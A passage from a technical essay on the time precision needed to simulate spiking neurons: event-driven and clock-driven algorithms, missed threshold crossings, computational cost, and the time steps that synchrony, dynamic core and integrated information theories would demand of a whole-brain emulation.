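Hanuschkin, Kunkel and colleagues (2010) extended the approach in *A General and Efficient Method for Incorporating Precise Spike Times*. According to NEST's *Simulations with precise spike times*, the 2010 neuron model finds the threshold crossing by iterative search instead of interpolation. The search can keep narrowing the interval that contains the crossing, whereas the precision of interpolation depends on the time step. The method works for any neuron with a threshold condition, whatever its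 equations between spikes.

### Threshold crossings between tests

Before a program can calculate a spike's time, it has to establish that the neuron fired. Suppose a neuron with no constant current is at 19.97 mV. A synaptic current is raising its voltage by 2.3 mV per millisecond and decays with a time constant of 2 ms, while the leak lowers the voltage by 2.0 mV per millisecond. With a membrane time constant of 10 ms, the voltage is

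$$V(t) = 25.72\,e^{-t/10} - 5.75\,e^{-t/2}$$

The voltage passes 20 mV at 0.13 ms, peaks at 20.011 mV and drops below 20 mV again at 0.43 ms. After 1 ms it is 19.78 mV. A program that tests the voltage only at the start and end of this 1 ms step misses the spike.

Krishnan and colleagues devised a test that detects every threshold crossing in neurons with linear equations. They calculate which combinations of voltage and synaptic current lead to a crossing within the coming interval, rather than following the voltage forward. The program checks whether the neuron's present state is one of these combinations, which form a region. For a neuron with exponentially decaying synaptic current, part of the region's boundary is a straight line and part is a curve. Checking the curve is slow because it involves a fractional power, but a quick comparison with a second straight line rules out a spike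 for nearly all the states that will not produce one. If the neuron will fire, a separate search finds the spike time.

Sources differ on how many spikes the ordinary test misses. NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons* gives up to 5 missed spikes per second for the method of Hanuschkin and colleagues, in a network of around 10,000 neurons that each fire about 10 times a second. This is up to one spike in 20,000, whereas Krishnan and colleagues give a figure below one in 100 million.

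The two figures probably measure different things. Krishnan and colleagues measured the fraction of tests in which the neuron was in a state that would lead to a missed spike. The test runs whenever an input arrives, so a neuron is tested thousands of times for every spike it fires. NEST's network has 15 million synapses, which means about 150 million tests per second. At one failure per 100 million tests, the network would miss 1.5 spikes per second, which is of the same order as NEST's figure. On this reading, the earlier estimate of less than one missed spike per 100 seconds in a network of 100,000 neurons is far too low, because it applied the fraction to spikes instead of tests. Missed spikes would still be rare, and the complete test removes them.

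### An event-driven simulation of two neurons

For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose constant current drives it towards $V_\infty$, the two formulas that an event-driven program needs give the voltage after a time *s* and the time until the next spike:

$$V(t+s) = V_\infty - (V_\infty - V(t))\,e^{-s/10}, \qquad s_{next} = 10 \ln\frac{V_\infty - V(t)}{V_\infty - 20}$$

Suppose neuron A receives 575 pA and neuron B 570 pA, so that $V_\infty$ is 23 mV for A and 22.8 mV for B. Each neuron's spikes reach the other after 0.25 ms and instantly raise its voltage by 0.05 mV. Neither neuron has a refractory period, and both start at the reset voltage.

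| Time | Event | Next spike of A | Next spike of B | Spike in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Start | 20.369 ms | 20.971 ms | none |
| 20.369 ms | A fires and resets | 40.738 ms | 20.971 ms | reaches B at 20.619 ms |
| 20.619 ms | Spike raises B from 19.900 to 19.950 mV | 40.738 ms | 20.798 ms | none |
| 20.798 ms | B fires and resets | 40.738 ms | 41.769 ms | reaches A at 21.048 ms |
| 21.048 ms | Spike raises A from 1.509 to 1.559 mV | 40.714 ms | 41.769 ms | none |

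Each row after the first is the earliest remaining entry in the program's lists of predicted spikes and deliveries. Scheduled deliveries never change, but predicted spikes can. For example, an inhibitory spike of the same size at 20.619 ms would have postponed B's spike to 21.14 ms.

The same 0.05 mV advanced B's next spike by 0.17 ms and A's by only 0.02 ms, because B was close to its threshold and A had just reset. On a 1 ms grid, both neurons would again have fired their first spikes at 21 ms. The event-driven program needed four updates to reach 21.048 ms, whereas a clock-driven program with a 0.1 ms step would have updated each neuron about 210 times.

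With more neurons, the program keeps the predictions in a priority queue, a data structure that keeps the earliest entry available without sorting the whole list. A newly emitted spike takes at least the shortest delay to arrive, so once the program has processed the spikes already in transit, predictions due within that time are final.

### Neurons whose next spike is harder to predict

The logarithm in the example gives the time of the next spike directly because the synapses act instantly and the drive between events is constant. If the synaptic current decays instead, the voltage contains two different exponentials, and no comparable formula gives the time it crosses threshold. According to *Spiking neural networks*, the simplest event-driven algorithms are more limited than the example and cover only neurons that fire at the moment an input arrives.

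Romain Brette developed exact methods for such neurons. Brette and colleagues mention one for synapses that add an exponentially decaying current and another for synapses that change the membrane's conductance, or how easily current flows through it. For exponential currents, according to Zheng and colleagues, his method finds the roots of a polynomial. The neuron that briefly crossed the threshold above shows how a polynomial comes in. If $x = e^{-t/10}$, then $e^{-t/2}$ is $x^5$, and the crossing condition becomes

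$$25.72\,x - 5.75\,x^5 = 20$$

Standard methods can count the solutions of such an equation within an interval, so the program can first check whether the neuron will fire and only then search for the spike time. The substitution works when the two time constants have a simple ratio, here 5 to 1.

Event-driven methods also exist for some nonlinear neurons. Tonnelier, Belmabrouk and Martinez, in *Event-driven simulations of nonlinear integrate-and-fire neurons*, treat the quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage accelerates into a spike instead of stopping at a fixed threshold. In rescaled units its equation is

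$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V^2 - I_{th}$$

A neuron whose voltage is below $\sqrt{I_{th}}$ returns to rest. Above that value, the voltage goes to infinity in a finite time

$$t_f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I_{th}}}\,\mathrm{artanh}\frac{\sqrt{I_{th}}}{V(0)}$$

which defines the spike time. If $I_{th}$ is 1 and the starting voltage is 2, for example, the neuron fires after 0.55 time units.

With exponentially decaying synaptic currents, the voltage still has an exact formula in terms of Bessel functions, but the program has to search for the spike time. It first checks whether the neuron will fire at all, then solves a simpler neuron model to get a starting guess. Tonnelier and colleagues simulated 100 neurons that each received 10,000 random spikes per second. One second of simulated time took about 20 minutes on a laptop, mainly because each of the roughly one million input spikes could change when a neuron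 would fire.

Where no formula exists, Zheng and colleagues divide the range of voltages, rather than time, into small intervals. Inside each interval, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron approximates the original equation, and the program calculates when the voltage will leave the interval. Each exit is an event for that neuron alone, so a neuron is updated more often when it is about to fire than when its voltage is changing slowly. With linear interpolation between the ends of an interval of width $\Delta v$, the error is proportional to $\Delta v^2$. Better interpolation points make it proportional to $\Delta v^4$, but only for neurons with a single variable. The method covers more models than those with a formula, but its spike times are exact only for the approximate neuron.

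### Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and electrical synapses

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no explicit solution, so a program has to integrate them even to find a neuron's state when a spike arrives. The neuron also has no strict threshold. Whether an input leads to a spike depends on the voltage and on how far several types of ion channel have opened. A program could integrate forward to predict the next spike, but the next input might invalidate the prediction, and much of the computation would be wasted.

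The method of Zheng and colleagues can handle such neurons in principle. They used it on the Morris–Lecar model, a simplified two-variable relative of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, by dividing the plane of possible states into triangles. The number of pieces grows quickly with more variables, and they describe dividing the full state space as prohibitive for large systems. Another approach stores precalculated solutions in a table, but Zheng and colleagues say the tables become cumbersome when the simulation has to be accurate. William Lytton and Michael Hines gave each neuron its own variable time step, which shrinks as a spike approaches. The neurons are then at different simulated times, so the program has to bring a receiving neuron to the arrival time of each spike.

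Event-driven simulation of these models is therefore possible but approximate. *Event- and Time-Driven Techniques Using Parallel CPU-GPU Co-processing for Spiking Neural Networks* reports the speed of four event-driven and four time-driven methods, each simulating leaky integrate-and-fire, adaptive exponential and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons.

Electrical synapses pose a different problem. They are small channels, also called gap junctions, that join two neurons directly and pass current between them whenever their voltages differ. The current into neuron *i* from neuron *j* is

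$$I_{ij} = g\,(V_j - V_i)$$

where *g* is the conductance of the junction. This current flows all the time, so no list of spikes can represent it. The program can't calculate one neuron's voltage without the other's. If junctions link a thousand neurons, it has to solve all thousand together, and one neuron's next spike depends on the voltages of all the rest. Brette and colleagues point out that such interactions can require far more operations than spikes do, and they leave them out of their comparison of algorithms.

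Using off-grid spike times in a clock-driven program does not solve this. The hybrid method treats neurons as independent within a step because every spike takes at least one step to arrive, but electrical synapses act without that delay. They connect many inhibitory neurons in the cortex and can help synchronize them, so a detailed brain simulation would probably need them.

### How much the methods cost

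A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each active once a second on average, receives a spike every 0.1 ms on average. An event-driven program updates it 10,000 times a second, as often as a clock-driven program with a 0.1 ms step. For 100,000 such neurons, either program makes a billion updates per simulated second. If each synapse instead averages 10 spikes a second, the event-driven program needs ten times as many updates, while the clock-driven program needs the same number.

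Each event also takes more work. Suppose *N* neurons fire *F* times a second and have *p* synapses each. In the notation of Brette and colleagues, the two costs per simulated second are roughly

$$\text{clock-driven: } c_U\,\frac{N}{h} + c_P\,F N p \qquad\qquad \text{event-driven: } (c_U + c_S + c_Q)\,F N p$$

Here $c_U$ is the computation needed to update a neuron and $c_P$ is that needed to add one spike's effect, usually a simple addition. For every spike that reaches a synapse, the event-driven program has to update the neuron, make a new prediction (which takes computation $c_S$) and change the queue ($c_Q$). It has the advantage when input is sparse. With 100 inputs at 1 spike per second each, the neuron needs 100 updates per second instead of 10,000.

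In a common type of priority queue, the time per operation grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the queue adds only about one comparison. Rainer Engelken's SparseProp (2023) applies this to large, sparsely connected networks. Earlier event-driven programs often advanced every neuron at every spike, which took time proportional to the number of neurons, *N*. SparseProp updates only the neurons that a spike reaches, so with a fixed number of connections per neuron, the computing time per spike grows with log *N*. Engelken simulated a million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and reported a speed-up of more than 10,000 times over earlier event-based programs. The speed-up depends on sparse connections, because a spike that reaches 10,000 neurons still requires 10,000 new predictions.

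The program can generate random background spikes and put them in a queue, but input that represents thousands of outside neurons adds thousands of events per second. Replacing these spikes with continuous noise is difficult because, as *Event-Driven Simulation of Spiking Neurons* describes, the neuron then no longer follows a predictable path between events. Even for the simplest noisy neurons, the distribution of the time to the next spike has no closed-form expression.

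The comparison above counts updates at the same time step and doesn't account for accuracy. Morrison and colleagues argue that a fair test compares running times at the same error. In their 12,800-neuron network, the grid-bound program was faster if a single-neuron spike-time error above 0.023 ms was acceptable. Below that, the summing version with off-grid spikes was faster, because it could use a much longer step. Rounding alone causes an average error of 0.023 ms at a step of about 0.05 ms. So rounding is faster if a 0.1 ms grid is accurate enough for the model, but off-grid spikes are faster for the 0.01 ms accuracy that the Hansel network needed.

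The break-even error fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of incoming spikes. At a step of 0.125 ms, every additional 1,000 incoming spikes per second per neuron added 0.3 seconds to the running time of the grid-bound program, 0.8 seconds to that of the summing version and 1.3 seconds to that of the sorting version. The order of interpolation made little difference, so a modeller who uses off-grid spikes has little reason to choose a method less accurate than cubic interpolation.

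Off-grid methods also suit computers with many processors. A single event queue would make the processors wait for one another at every event, whereas a hybrid program only has to exchange spikes once per shortest delay. According to Krishnan and colleagues, Hanuschkin and colleagues found that detecting spikes after the threshold crossing was as accurate as predicting them and took less computation. The hybrid method is therefore the better default for a densely connected network in which all neurons communicate by delayed spikes.

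### What "exact" means

Tonnelier and colleagues call a simulation exact if it obtains spike times from an analytical formula for the voltage. The computer still has to evaluate the formula, often through a search that stops at some tolerance. Tonnelier and colleagues' own simulations reached a precision of about $10^{-7}$ ms. Morrison and colleagues reached $10^{-14}$ ms with a clock-driven program, and they argue that how closely a program can approach the true solution depends on the neuron model, not on whether the program is event-driven or clock-driven.

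Exact methods also do not make the spikes of a chaotic network reproducible. According to NEST, tiny differences in rounding between computers lead to completely different spikes with both kinds of algorithm. An exact method still gives accurate single-neuron behaviour, and it gives more reliable network statistics where these are sensitive to timing errors.

According to NEST, this much precision can matter even though biological neurons are noisy, because any noise should be an explicit part of the model and not a side effect of the program that solves it. Rounding errors are also a poor substitute for biological noise, since they move different neurons' spikes to the same instants. Still, NEST's guidance is against using the most precise method by default when a faster one leaves the relevant statistics unchanged.

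Sometimes the model has no unique solution. *Collective irregular dynamics in balanced networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons* (Politi, Ullner and Torcini, 2018) studies a network in which each spike arrives after exactly 0.55 ms and instantly changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Because the delays are equal, one excitatory spike can lift several neurons over the threshold at the same instant, and their spikes reach any shared target together.

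If one of these spikes is excitatory and another inhibitory, the result can depend on the order in which the program applies them. In one of the study's parameter sets, an excitatory spike adds 0.5 mV and an inhibitory one subtracts 2.5 mV. A target neuron at 19.7 mV, with a threshold of 20 mV, reaches 20.2 mV and fires if the excitatory spike comes first. If the inhibitory spike comes first, or if the program adds the two, the voltage ends at 17.7 mV and the neuron does not fire. The equations do not specify an order, so the modeller has to add a rule. Politi and colleagues summed all the simultaneous inputs and then tested the threshold.

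Until the modeller makes that choice, the model has no single exact solution, and the artifactual part of its synchrony is undefined. Politi and colleagues found that the number of simultaneous spikes grew with the square root of the network's size, while the total number of spikes grew in proportion to the size, so the ambiguity mattered less in larger networks. A modeller can also avoid the ambiguity by giving the connections different delays, so that spikes don't arrive together, or by using synaptic currents that act gradually, so that the order of simultaneous spikes doesn't affect the voltage.

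## What time step synchrony and dynamic core theories would demand

If consciousness depends on synchrony, a simple argument limits the time step *h*. Suppose neurons contribute to the same experience only if they fire within some window *w* of one another. An emulation must then place their spikes within *w* of one another. A program that rounds spike times to a grid can't place them more precisely than its time step, so *h* must be no larger than *w*.

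The argument has gaps. Most of the theorists give no figure for *w*, and a coarse grid can put spikes within *w* that don't belong there. It is also unclear how closely an emulation has to match the brain. It might only have to resolve the window, so that only the spikes that should coincide do, or it might have to reproduce the network's overall degree of synchrony, or even every spike of every neuron. These standards lead to very different time steps.

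### How wide the window is

Engel and colleagues come closest to giving a number for the synchrony window, but the millisecond scale they describe could mean 1 ms or 5 ms. Crick and Koch asked only for "semi-synchronous" firing in oscillations of around 40 Hz, so their window is presumably a fraction of a 25 ms cycle. The dynamic core hypothesis requires a cluster of neurons to become integrated within hundreds of milliseconds, but sets no window for individual spikes.

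The window probably has no sharp cutoff, because the combined effect of two spikes shrinks gradually as the gap between them grows. If the receiving neuron has a membrane time constant of 10 ms, the effect of the first spike has decayed to 90% when the second arrives 1 ms later, to 61% after 5 ms and to 37% after 10 ms.

The second premise, that an emulation must place spikes within *w*, is too weak, because the emulation must also keep some spikes outside that window. If synchrony binds features into objects, the neurons for one object must fire at different times from the neurons for another. A 25 ms step would put every spike in a 40 Hz cycle on the same grid point, so the neurons for both objects would fire in perfect synchrony.

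A time step as long as the coincidence window is too coarse to classify spike pairs reliably. Suppose the window *w* and the step *h* are both 1 ms. Two spikes 1.5 ms apart should fall outside the window, but rounding puts them 1 ms apart, inside the window, half the time and 2 ms apart otherwise. Rounding can misclassify any pair whose true separation is between 1 and 2 ms. With a step of 0.1 ms, it can misclassify only pairs between 1 and 1.1 ms apart.

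This supports Morrison and colleagues' tenfold rule of thumb, which sets the time step at a tenth of the window, or 0.1 ms for a 1 ms window and 0.5 ms for a 5 ms window. Even if Crick and Koch's window were the whole 25 ms cycle, the rule would give a step of 2.5 ms.

### Phase errors in a gamma rhythm

For a theory based on oscillations, it is natural to express a timing error as a fraction of the cycle. If a neuron fires at frequency *f*, a delay of one time step shifts its spike by

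$$360 \times f \times h \text{ degrees}$$

with *f* in hertz and *h* in seconds. Rounding up to the grid can cause a phase error of almost this size.

| Time step | Largest phase error at 40 Hz | Largest phase error at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 14.4° | 36° |
| 0.1 ms | 1.44° | 3.6° |
| 0.01 ms | 0.144° | 0.36° |

An error of 14.4° is 4% of a cycle, and it has little effect on how closely spikes appear to follow the rhythm. A common measure of this is 1 if all spikes occur at the same phase and 0 if they are spread evenly over the cycle. If threshold crossings are equally likely anywhere within a step, rounding multiplies the measure by

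$$\frac{\sin(\pi f h)}{\pi f h}$$

which is 0.997 at 40 Hz with a 1 ms step. Someone who rounded the spikes of a real brain to the nearest millisecond afterwards would hardly weaken its gamma rhythm.

In a simulation, though, the network continues from the rounded times. The regularly firing neuron in the earlier example lost 0.63 ms (about 11°) per cycle on a 1 ms grid and was half a cycle behind after 16 spikes. The formula gives the error from rounding once, so it can't show whether neurons will stay synchronized.

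### Reproducing the degree of synchrony

Weakly coupled neurons need much more precise timing than *w* suggests. Take two neurons that each fire once per cycle, and let $d_n$ be the time between their spikes in cycle *n*. Suppose the second neuron's own period is longer by *δ*, and that the connections between them remove a fraction *k* of the gap in every cycle. Then

$$d_{n+1} = (1-k)\,d_n + \delta$$

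and the gap settles at *δ*/*k*. If *k* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.05 ms, the neurons settle 1 ms apart.

If a simulator gets the difference in periods wrong by *ε*, the settled gap changes by *ε*/*k*. With *k* at 0.05, an error of 0.05 ms per cycle changes the gap by 1 ms, which could double it or remove it. To get the gap right to 0.1 ms, the rule of thumb for a 1 ms window, the simulator has to keep *ε* below 0.005 ms. A grid can change the difference between two regular periods by up to a whole step, so *h* would have to be about 0.005 ms, 20 times shorter than the step needed to resolve the window.

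Irregular firing relaxes the requirement. If rounding errors vary randomly from cycle to cycle, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the resulting error in the gap is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}} \approx 3.2\,s$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the error in one cycle. For two neurons with independent rounding errors, *s* is about 0.41*h*. A step of nearly 0.08 ms would then be enough to keep the error in the gap to 0.1 ms.

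A negative *k* means the connections push the neurons' spike times apart. A time grid can still give two identical neurons the same spike times, so an error smaller than one time step can determine whether the pair ends up synchronized.

Real networks have many neurons and more complicated connections, but the equation shows why the required precision varies so much. It depends on how quickly the network corrects a gap and how irregularly its neurons fire. The 128-neuron network of Hansel and colleagues is a demanding example, since its spike times had to be accurate to 0.01 ms. A brain probably contains both demanding and less demanding regions, and a theory of consciousness doesn't specify *k* for any of them.

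The required step also depends on how the program calculates spike times. For the neuron with constant input, linear interpolation within a step gives an error of at most $h^2/80$ ms, with *h* in milliseconds, so a step of about 0.6 ms is enough to time a spike to within 0.005 ms. The shortest synaptic delay may cap the step at a smaller value, such as 0.25 ms in the 128-neuron network. Morrison and colleagues found that the error in that network's synchrony was at least ten times smaller with off-grid spikes than with grid-bound ones at the same step. The error was smaller still when the program processed incoming spikes in order.

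So *h* can be longer than the timing precision a theory requires, or even longer than *w*, if the program calculates spike times within the step. The theory sets a limit on errors in relative spike times, which becomes a limit on *h* only for a particular network and method of calculation.

### Reproducing individual spike trains

No time step would make an emulation of a chaotic network match the original spike by spike for long. Suppose a timing error grows tenfold every 50 ms. An initial error of 0.01 ms reaches 1 ms after 100 ms. Making the initial error a trillion times smaller, $10^{-14}$ ms, which is near the limit of double-precision arithmetic, only delays this to 700 ms.

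The growth rate here is only an illustration. Morrison and colleagues say a very small time step is pointless for their own chaotic network, because any step that preserves the relevant large-scale measures is equally good.

Neither binding by synchrony nor the dynamic core hypothesis requires a simulation to reproduce the original brain's exact spikes. If a group of neurons fires together at 40 Hz, as the original group did, it meets Crick and Koch's condition even if every volley comes a few milliseconds earlier or later. In an emulation of a particular person, however, connections may change with the order of spikes, and the time step then has to be short enough for the learned connections to come out right. In the test by Brette and colleagues, that meant a step of 0.001 ms. This requirement comes from the aim of preserving the person's memories, not from a theory of consciousness.

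### The dynamic core's own simulations and measures

Tononi and Edelman built computer models of the brain before they proposed the dynamic core. *Reentry and the problem of integrating multiple cortical areas* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1992) simulated how reentry integrates the areas of the visual system. *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system .1* (Lumer, Edelman and Tononi, 1997) modelled the cortex and thalamus and studied how their loops produce fast synchronous rhythms. The companion paper, *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system .2*, tested the role of synchrony in the model by perturbing spike timing.

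Perturbing spike times is a good way to find *w*. A modeller can shift every spike by a random amount without changing the firing rates, and increase the shifts until the network stops working. The largest harmless shift estimates how much timing error the network tolerates. If the simulator rounds spikes to a grid, the test can't reveal sensitivity to shifts shorter than one time step.

The time step in a published model is weak evidence about what the theory behind it requires. Modellers choose a step to suit their neuron equations and computer, and a step that was adequate for a model of reentry may not be adequate for simulating a brain.

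Timing errors affect reentry. Suppose a signal takes 25 ms to go from the cortex to the thalamus and back, and one neuron at each end has to fire to pass it on. If each neuron fires half a time step late on average, a 1 ms time step lengthens the loop to 26 ms and slows its rhythm from 40 to 38.5 Hz. A 0.1 ms time step slows it to 39.8 Hz. These changes are modest, but loops of different lengths would slow by different proportions and could drift out of phase.

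The dynamic core hypothesis concerns statistics of the whole network. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe its central quantity, dynamical complexity, as a mathematical measure that is high when a network's activity is both integrated and differentiated. They add that the hypothesis links neural processes to experience but does not specify a sufficient basis for consciousness. It therefore provides no threshold of complexity from which to derive a time step.

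Such measures tolerate small timing errors. If an analyst counts spikes in 100 ms windows, rounding spike times to a 1 ms grid moves only about 0.5% of spikes into the next window, and rounding to a 0.1 ms grid moves about 0.05%.

They are less tolerant of changes in how strongly neurons are correlated. For two signals with a joint normal distribution and a correlation of *ρ*, the information that each carries about the other is

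$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2) \text{ bits}$$

If artifactual synchrony raised the correlation *ρ* between two Gaussian signals from 0.1 to 0.5, their mutual information would increase from 0.007 to 0.21 bits. If this happened throughout a network, the network would look more integrated but have fewer distinct patterns of activity. Ten groups of neurons that are each active or silent can form 1,024 patterns if they vary independently, but only two if they all switch together.

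The rule of thumb would allow a step of 10 ms or more for integration over hundreds of milliseconds. But a step can't exceed the shortest delay or refractory period in the network, and both can be a millisecond or less. The dynamic core hypothesis doesn't require precise timing of individual spikes, but the simulator must be precise enough to keep the correlations between groups roughly right. For networks like the cortical model of van Albada and colleagues, the usual 0.1 ms step is probably adequate.

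### Time grain in integrated information theory

Tononi later developed the dynamic core hypothesis into integrated information theory (IIT), which gives timescale a precise role. IIT identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself. Its measure of integrated information, Φ, depends on how much the system's present state implies about its past and future states, beyond what the separate parts imply. Φ is zero if dividing the system into parts loses none of this information. The current version uses a related quantity, $\varphi_s$, to determine which units form the conscious system and reserves Φ for the amount of consciousness.

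These calculations require a time grain *τ*, the interval between the present state and the past or future state. *τ* is a duration like *h*, but it is supposed to be a fact about the conscious system rather than a setting in a simulator. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows for updates lasting minutes, seconds, milliseconds or microseconds. The correct grain is the one that maximizes $\varphi_s$.

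In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi gave an intuitive reason to expect Φ to peak at some timescale. If one half of the brain were stimulated in many different ways, the other half would show no effects after a tenth of a millisecond, so Φ would be zero. After about 100 ms the different stimuli would have had different effects, and waiting much longer would add nothing. He expected the maximum to lie between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, give 100 to 300 ms as the theory's current prediction.

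Two units that tend to copy each other show how such a peak arises. Each is on or off and can switch at any moment. If their states differ, each switches to match the other at a rate of 0.05 per millisecond. If their states agree, each switches away at a rate of 0.001 per millisecond. With the joint states in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the rates form the matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -0.002 & 0.001 & 0.001 & 0 \\ 0.05 & -0.1 & 0 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0 & -0.1 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0.001 & 0.001 & -0.002 \end{pmatrix}$$

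Each row lists the rates of moving from one state to the others, and the negative number is the total rate of leaving. The probabilities of moving between states over an interval *τ* are

$$P(\tau) = e^{Q\tau}$$

Integrated information approaches zero as *τ* becomes very short or very long. When *τ* is very short, $P(\tau)$ is close to the identity matrix. After 0.1 ms, each joint state is still the same with a probability of at least 0.99. Each unit's own state predicts its future almost perfectly, so cutting the connection between the units loses almost no information. When *τ* is very long, all four rows of $P(\tau)$ become the same. The units are then on together or off together about 98% of the time, whatever state they started in, so their present state doesn't help predict their distant future.

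In between, each unit affects the other. Having unit B on instead of off at the start raises the probability that unit A is on after *τ* ms by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-0.002\,\tau} - e^{-0.1\,\tau}\right)$$

With a plus sign instead of the minus, the same formula gives A's effect on itself.

| *τ* | Effect of A on itself | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 1 ms | 0.951 | 0.047 |
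| 10 ms | 0.674 | 0.306 |
| 40 ms | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| 100 ms | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| 1,000 ms | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The effect of B on A is largest at about 40 ms. It rises and falls for the same reasons as $\varphi_s$, which would take more work to calculate and could peak at a different *τ*.

A simulator of these units needn't use a 40 ms step. With Euler's method and a 1 ms step, the effect of B on A after 40 ms is 0.454 instead of 0.452. With a 10 ms step it is 0.461, still within 2%. A program could also calculate $e^{Qh}$ exactly, and then any step that divides 40 ms would give the correct answer. The time grain limits the step *h* only because the simulation has to reproduce the transitions over *τ*.

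### Finding the grain with the greatest causal power

In theory, finding the grain means calculating integrated information (Φ) for every way of grouping a system's units, updates and states. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) showed that Φ can be larger for coarse groupings than for the finest units when those units are noisy or when several of their states lead to the same outcome. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) extended the search to groups that span several updates and are described only by their inputs and outputs.

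The most detailed method comes from Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*. They start from micro units, the finest that anyone could observe and manipulate, which have two states and change in discrete updates. A macro unit combines one or more micro units over *τ* updates, and a rule assigns every possible sequence of their states to "on" or "off". In one of their illustrations, a macro unit's state depends on the last eight micro updates but can change at every update, so a long time grain doesn't mean that the system changes only at long intervals.

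In a small worked example, two micro units had a $\varphi_s$ of 0.005. Each was likely to turn on only if both were already on. Treating the pair as one macro unit raised $\varphi_s$ to 0.788, because the pair was far more predictable than its members. This example grouped units, not updates. A single micro unit can never gain from a longer time grain, because its randomness accumulates from one update to the next. A peak at a longer grain therefore requires interaction between units. In the copying example, A's effect on itself likewise only falls with *τ*.

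The search quickly becomes unmanageable. For *n* constituents over *τ* updates, the number of possible rules is

$$2^{2^{\tau n}} - 2$$

Two micro units have 14 rules over one update, 65,534 over two and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ over three. Marshall and colleagues reduce the number by building units up in levels and excluding groups that are less integrated than some of their own members, but nobody can carry out the search on a brain.

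### Time grains in recordings

Researchers have instead looked for the peak in small samples of brain activity. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, first tested the idea on a model of two signals that influenced each other after a delay of ten time steps. Φ was highest at a *τ* of ten steps, as expected.

They then analysed recordings from 15 places across the brain of each of 13 fruit flies, two places at a time. Φ was highest at the shortest intervals when they compared the state at one moment with the state *τ* later, and at the longest when they averaged the signal over periods of length *τ* and compared successive periods. Neither method gave a peak in Φ at an intermediate *τ*. The ratio of Φ in awake flies to Φ in anaesthetized flies peaked at about 5 ms, but only with the first method.

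This weakly supports the theory, which selects the time grain by Φ, not by a ratio between two conditions. Leung and Tsuchiya checked whether the missing peak could come from variable delays between signals or from parts of the brain they had not recorded. In their models, Φ still peaked at the right interval despite these complications, so neither seems to explain the fly results by itself.

*Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* found a clearer result in spikes recorded from the primary visual cortex of rodents. Φ was highest at a *τ* of 40 to 50 ms, within the range Tononi predicted, and at that *τ* it was lower in dreamless sleep than in waking. But the theory needs the peak for the whole brain, which may differ from the peak in a small set of neurons.

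The rule of thumb would give a step of 0.5 ms if the true grain were 5 ms, and 4.5 ms if it were 45 ms. Both steps are longer than the 0.1 ms already common in simulations.

### Whether a brain has a well-defined time grain

There may be no correct value of *τ*. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue that the formula for Φ doesn't give a definite answer for most physical systems. They don't object to the size of the search, because they accept that a quantity can exist even if nobody can compute it.

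They begin with a problem in the version of IIT current at the time, which required a measure of distance between states but gave no principled way to choose that measure for units with more than two states. Another problem is that calculating Φ involves treating all past states as equally likely. A neuron's voltage varies continuously and has no precise upper or lower limit, so there is no uniform distribution over its possible values.

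Their objection about memory is the most relevant to time grain. Calculating Φ requires the probability of the next state given only the present one, but under many descriptions of a system, that probability also depends on the past. In their example, a number goes up or down by 1 at random, and an observer records only whether it is above or below a threshold. If the number is 1 above the threshold, there is an even chance that it will be recorded as above next time. If it is higher, it will certainly be recorded as above. The probability therefore can't be determined from the record "above" alone. It also can't be found by averaging over a uniform distribution of possible values, because the number has no upper or lower limit and so no such distribution exists.

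The same difficulty arises for a regularly firing neuron if we record only whether it fired in each millisecond. If it fires about every 20 ms, the chance that a silent neuron will spike in the next millisecond is about 1 in 20 on average, but it is almost zero just after a spike and almost 1 about 20 ms later. Barrett and Mediano argue that, because Φ is a maximum over all descriptions, a single description with memory is enough to leave it undefined. Barrett and colleagues repeat the objections about memory and continuous states for IIT 4.0, and conclude that its procedure gives no output for brains. They also regard the measures in studies like those on flies and rodents as proxies for Φ, not approximations to it.

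The method of Marshall and colleagues appears to answer the objection about memory for a finite system. To find the effect of a macro unit's state, they average with equal weight over all the sequences of micro states that produce it, which gives the hidden history a definite distribution. But this works only if the system has a finest level with a finite number of states and no memory. Brains may have such a level, but nobody has identified it, and voltages in continuous time don't meet these conditions.

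IIT therefore can't yet supply a time grain for a brain, let alone a time step for an emulation. Its proponents also look for this grain in physical causes, so for an emulation they would examine the computer's hardware rather than the simulated neurons.

### What a finer step would cost an emulation

The strictest plausible requirement is a time step of about 0.01 ms, a tenth of the length commonly used, so the computing resources needed for shorter steps matter. A rough estimate for the human cortex can assume 16 billion neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and firing once a second. It can also assume that the longest synaptic delay is 20 ms and that each neuron stores one eight-byte number for every time step within that delay.

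| Time step | Neuron updates per simulated second | Spike deliveries per simulated second | Memory for incoming spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 2.7 terabytes |
| 0.1 ms | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 26 terabytes |
| 0.01 ms | $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 260 terabytes |
| 0.001 ms | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 2,600 terabytes |

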